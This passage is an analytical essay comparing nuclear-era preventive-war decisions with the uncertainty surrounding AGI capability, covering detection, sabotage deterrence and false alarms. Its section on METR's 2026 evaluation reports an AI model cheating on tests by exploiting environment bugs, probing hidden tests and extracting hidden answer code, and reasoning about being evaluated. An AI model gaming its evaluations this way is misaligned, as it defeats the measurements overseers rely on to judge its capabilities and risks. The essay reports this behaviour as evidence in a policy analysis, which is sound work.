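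The probabilities describe how unpredictable each side looks to the other. They do not mean that governments decide on war at random. In reality, the attacker also usually has some evidence, which should reduce the number of mistakes.

Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On their reading, the United States attacked a much weaker country on ambiguous evidence because it could not rule out that Iraq was arming and expected an armed Iraq to be far more dangerous. An attack can therefore be a reasonable choice even if the attacker is wrong about the facts. Their account fits Bush's refusal to wait for final proof.

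The model is better at explaining why weak evidence did not prevent the invasion of Iraq than why the invasion came in March 2003. In the last months before the invasion, inspectors were back in Iraq and the uncertainty was shrinking, and further inspections were an obvious way to reduce what remained. The model also leaves out the Bush administration's other reasons for war.

### When doubt held leaders back

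Uncertainty has also restrained leaders. Bush's refusal to bomb al Kibar is the best example, because doubt about Syria's weapons programme was one of his stated reasons and the military risk was small. Doubt about targets was an argument against attacking China, and Kennedy questioned the commando raid partly because he thought the Americans knew too little about conditions inside China. Doubt may also have made it easier for Nasser not to attack Dimona.

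In other cases leaders held back for reasons that clearer evidence would not have removed. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. According to Fuhrmann, Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". He and Kreps found that condemnation does not deter attackers, but it may have deterred India, since a factor can matter in one decision without showing up across a whole data set. The United States held back in Korea because it feared a very destructive war, and in China because President Johnson faced an election and wanted to avoid a wider conflict in Asia.

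The case for restraint also has a formal version in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which questions the usual assumption in models of preventive war that states know how power will shift. In its model, states instead estimate these shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Preventive war can still happen, but less often than the older models predict, because a state that is unsure whether it is falling behind has less reason to fight now.

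This conflicts with Debs and Monteiro less than it seems, because the two models concern different kinds of ignorance. In *Known Unknowns*, the attacker knows that a successful secret programme would be very dangerous but not whether one exists, which tends to make waiting look dangerous. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states do not know how far or how fast power will shift, which gives them some reason to wait. In 1963 Kennedy had little doubt that a Chinese bomb would transform Asia. Robert Johnson's studies introduced this second kind of doubt, and they probably did more to weaken the case for an attack than any gap in the photographs of Baotou.

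## How AI capability compares with the nuclear cases

Governments that considered attacking a nuclear programme had to rely on forecasts, some of which were badly wrong. The table applies the same five questions to the nuclear cases and adds China's 1964 test.

| Case | Advance foreseen? | Event detected? | Attributed? | Weapon status established? | Governments agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
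| Soviet Union, 1949 | Yes, but the forecast date was nearly four years late | Yes, in five days | Yes | In part | Largely |
| China, 1964 | Yes, to within a few months | Yes | Yes | In part | Largely |
| Israel | Yes, from 1960 | No known test | Did not arise | Slowly, by 1974 | No |
| Vela flash, 1979 | Only in general | A flash, probably nuclear | No | No | No |
| India, 1974 | The capability, but not the date | Yes | Yes | No | No |
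| India, 1998 | Not so soon | Yes on 11 May, no on 13 May | Yes | Largely | Only that India had tested |
| South Africa | Yes | Only the test site | Did not arise | Only in 1993 | No |
| North Korea | Yes, but probably too early | Yes, all six tests | Yes | Slowly, by 2017 | Eventually |
| Iraq before 1991 | In part | No | Did not arise | Only afterwards | Broadly, but they underestimated it |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | A false alarm | No event | Did not arise | Only after the invasion | No |

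When a state openly tested a large bomb, other governments detected the explosion and knew whose it was. They took much longer to work out what weapons the state had.

### The five questions applied to AI

Several American companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, so everyone has had general warning of it, but the date is much less certain. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of separate papers, contains forecasts that differ by decades. Miles Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away. They define the goal differently, which explains part of the gap. Even so,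 the gap is much larger than the CIA's four-year error about the Soviet bomb.

AGI could arrive without any single event to mark it, so it is unclear what a government should try to detect. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". A government might learn of AGI from a company's claim. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a leading American AI company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it said represented AGI. A real government would first have to decide whether to believe the company.

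Attribution is easier with AI because developers usually put their names on their models, though outsiders may not know who else has a copy. Attacks on AI projects could be harder to attribute than the projects themselves because, as Mueller points out, a state might be able to keep a cyberattack or sabotage covert.

Governments would struggle most to establish what a system can do and to agree on what to call it. Dan Hendrycks, one of the main proponents of deterrence by sabotage, told Lawfare that people define AGI differently and that the definition "keeps changing". A measurement published in 2026 shows that even a single model can be hard to assess.

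### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published three very different estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

The estimates differ because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

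| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the lowest figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

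A simplified calculation shows how the treatment of a few long tasks can matter so much. Analysts fit an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple version, the odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are

odds = (h/t)^b

where h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 and about 0.43, which gives b ≈ 1.6 and a horizon of about 9.5 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the second figure to 70 per cent, b falls to about 0.39 and the horizon jumps to about 141 hours. Nobody has tried the model on anything longer than 16 hours, so the new horizon is an extrapolation from a nearly flat curve.

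METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but both kinds of evidence have weaknesses also seen in the nuclear cases. The scores came from the developer, just as inspectors in South Africa had to rely on records that officials there had chosen to keep. A judgement based on a trend will also miss a sudden departure from that trend.

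OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the two informally understood that the review covered only confidential information, and that its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. In 1949 Britain could check the American finding by flying its own planes through the debris, but a foreign government has no similar way to check METR's work on an American model. By early September, METR had not published a time horizon for a newer model.

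### The software around the model

A result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages, among other things, what information the model has from earlier steps. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

A harness can also change how well a model does. For example, a model might score 60 per cent with a standard harness used for every company's models and 90 per cent with one its developer designed.

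Both scores would be valid. Someone choosing between companies' models would want the lower one, since it allows a comparison under equal conditions. A rival government should probably give more weight to the higher one, because the developer can use its own software with its own model.

### The comparison with disputed yields

The uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the dispute over India's 1998 nuclear tests, when the official yields were about four times the first independent estimates. In both cases the answer depended on how analysts interpreted the data, and the organisation with the best access had an interest in the result. The uncertainty didn't prevent some broader judgements. Nobody doubted that India could make fission bombs, and METR could reach a conclusion about automated research without a reliable time horizon. The range is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, though, since METR's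 highest figure is about 24 times its lowest.

But an underground explosion has one true yield, which close measurements could establish even if outsiders never learn it. Better instruments would not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating should count, because that depends on what the tester wants to know. An employer who wants working software would count stolen answers as failures. A government worried about cyberattacks might see the same behaviour as evidence of a dangerous skill, although a test environment is probably much easier to break into than a military network.

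A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. By contrast, seismometers do not affect how a bomb explodes, although rock can distort the signal they record.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Several supposed differences between AI and nuclear weapons are only differences of degree. People disagree about what AGI means, but Israel and the United States also disagreed about what it meant to introduce a nuclear weapon. AI has civilian uses, and so do enrichment plants. The nuclear cases were usually clearer on these points, though some were not clear at all.

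However, AI has no close parallel to the physics of a nuclear explosion. A chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, even when the result is too small to detect, whereas AI capability improves by degrees, and faster at some tasks than at others. IAPS describes even a natural candidate for a threshold, the point at which AI can improve AI by itself, as "quite fuzzy and continuous".

Every bomb design also needs fissile material. Better designs need less, which is one reason official planning figures differ, but eight kilograms of plutonium has been a usable benchmark for decades. Advanced AI needs computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A limit on chips that kept a country well short of some capability this year might therefore not do so in three years.

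Finally, nobody can copy uranium, so the inspectors in South Africa could look for missing material in the enrichment plant's accounts. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief can copy it while the owner keeps the original, and no inventory will show a loss. A thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale. IAPS suggests that China's shortage of computing power might prevent it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

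Copying also makes preventive attack less effective. Bombing a data centre destroys its chips but not the copies of a model stored elsewhere. In the rule for when to strike, this reduces the share of the expected loss that an attack prevents. But the rival would lose much of its ability to run the model until it found new chips, which might be enough for an attacker that only wanted to delay its rival.

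### What a rival could observe

Advanced AI currently depends on large data centres full of specialised chips, which a rival can look for. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and trade records may show where chips went. But *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that AI leaves no radiological signature and that dozens of facilities around the world have the computing power, electricity and expertise it needs.

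Nuclear analysts can use physical constants to turn observations into estimates. As a rule of thumb, a reactor that burns natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so a 40-megawatt reactor that runs for 250 days makes about 10 kilograms. Analysts may be wrong about how long the reactor ran or at what power, but they know how to convert those figures into an estimate of the plutonium it made.

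For a data centre, an equivalent estimate might be

effective training effort = P × T × u × e

where P is the power supply, T is the running time, u is the share of the computing devoted to the suspect project, and e is how much useful training the developer gets from each unit of energy. Outsiders may be able to estimate P and T. But suppose u could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent and e is uncertain by a factor of four. The highest estimate is then 36 times the lowest. Even an exact answer would give only the effort that went into training, and would leave open how capable the model turned out to be.

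AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable indicators of AI capability, and that governments should also track new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. Its main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it at much lower cost and with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

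R1 shows that counting chips can mislead, but the surprise may have been partly due to inattention. The article quotes a report suggesting that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research on DeepSeek. That seems closer to the case of Pokhran in 1998, when satellite pictures went unread, than to an advance that nobody could have seen.

Public releases are easier to interpret. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, which lets foreign experts test them directly. The results show the minimum a company can do, since it may have better systems it has not released.

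Spies could learn about unreleased systems, but China may learn more about American progress this way than the United States learns about China's. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as lax and Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate. Spying can also make a rivalry worse, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it. In the nuclear era, by contrast, a filter on a weather plane could detect a nuclear test without helping anyone build a bomb.

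Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work under these conditions. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure with relatively few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems easier to recognise. These standards might help with declared systems, but a government that wanted to hide a project could ignore them.

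### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict mutual sabotage and want to make it a stable deterrent. In their scheme, governments would talk to each other, develop ways to disable AI projects, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It works only if governments can tell when a project has become dangerous.

IAPS breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a rough probability for each. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70 per cent). It would then take action that delayed American development by at least six months (60 per cent). The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying them gives

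0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about 25 per cent. The figures are one author's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives about 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. None of these is an estimate of the probability of war, because the delay might come from cyberattacks alone.

AI Frontiers objects that governments would make dangerous mistakes, both by raising false alarms and by missing real advances. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design that put China ahead. A very fast advance could leave no time to gather better evidence, and each side might attack because it feared the other was about to.

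A numerical example shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. The warning signs appear in 80 per cent of cases when it is close and in 10 per cent of cases when it is not. If they appear, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

so about seven out of ten alarms are false. All these numbers are invented. But under the simple rule for when to strike, a government that needed only a 20 per cent belief would attack anyway.

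IAPS gives two good replies in defense of deterrence. First, a threat can work without a precise red line. NATO has not said exactly which Russian drones or aircraft it would shoot down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never shot any down. Second, a state could start with small acts of sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits are and leave time to negotiate. IAPS also expects any rapid AI advance to take months or years, long enough for others to notice.

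These replies deal better with unclear limits than with false alarms. A vague threat can deter a government that is racing towards superintelligence, but a government that is not racing can't avoid punishment by stopping. Iraq was in this position in 2003. Starting with minor sabotage would reduce the harm from a mistake if the other side recognised the attack as limited and did not retaliate on a larger scale.

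Mazarr rejects threats of preventive war and would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and reaches a more conditional view. Root also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of the technology, which could create conditions for cooperation. Governments that do not trust each other might therefore cooperate because they fear AI itself.

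### Whether a long period of doubt is dangerous

Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and may decide it is safer to act early. She prefers faster progress, as long as rivals can follow it. She also thinks AGI could later help governments predict how a crisis would develop and avoid misreading each other.

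This is almost the reverse of the original argument that AI gives a rival no clear moment to attack. Both start from the lack of a visible threshold, but in the original argument it leads leaders to wait, and in this one it leads them to miscalculate.

Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But most of those crises came after the Soviet test of 1949 had given the United States clear evidence of a Soviet bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after that test. Even if the arrival of AGI were equally clear, governments could remain just as unsure what a rival intended to do with it. The example also shows that prolonged uncertainty can produce repeated crises without a preventive war.

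Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps replies that speed has to come with transparency. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, so that states can check on each other without intrusive inspections. AI Frontiers calls most of these indicators unreliable. Kreps also acknowledges that states that reveal their progress could lose out to those that hide it.

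Her argument for speed therefore depends heavily on openness, which a race tends to discourage. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of doubt but might make it more dangerous, so her warning about prolonged doubt is easier to defend than her remedy of speed.

### What leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war over AGI unlikely. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, they concluded that the odds of an attack depend on leaders' beliefs and are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power. On this view, a leader who expects AGI to transform the balance of power may attack while its arrival is still in doubt, and a leader who is certain it has arrived may do nothing if he does not think it matters much.

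In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that experts who persuade governments that AI will change the world may also be making an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, though, since they might learn about the technology suddenly, in the middle of a crisis. Better information can also calm a government, as when Johnson's advisers became less inclined to attack China after they studied more closely what a Chinese bomb would mean.

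How much power AGI would bring is disputed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford describes the fear behind sabotage deterrence, which is that AGI would give one country an advantage so great that even nuclear-armed countries could not put up significant resistance. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such an advantage is very unlikely, because a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still retaliate and nobody could test a plan to disarm it under real conditions. If leaders accept Fearon's argument, they have much less reason to attack a rival's AI project.

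*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that other governments could feel threatened by American AI even if decisive superiority is impossible. They might also blame the US government for what private companies do. After Google DeepMind developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

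Patell and Guest think the United States could reduce the danger by showing that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival would have to believe that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to crush others. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival gives each claim a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The combined chance is then 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. Reducing only the last figure to 20 per cent lowers the combined chance to 5 per cent. But promises may not be enough, because a government's intentions can change once it has overwhelming power.

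Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads in AI. This would reduce both what an attacker could gain and what the United States could lose by falling behind. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack, since it could let American companies develop the technology, steal what it needed and try to put it to better use.

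Doubts about AGI might therefore strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks, as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says. Which effect is stronger would depend on how bad leaders thought the worst outcome could be and whether they believed they still had time to wait.

The lack of a clear threshold may matter less in the scenario that *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers relatively more likely, an attack by a state that already has AGI and wants to keep others from getting it. That state would know much more than any outsider about what its own system could do, so it would have a better idea of what it stood to lose if a rival caught up. But it would still have to estimate how close the rival was, which would be just as hard to observe.
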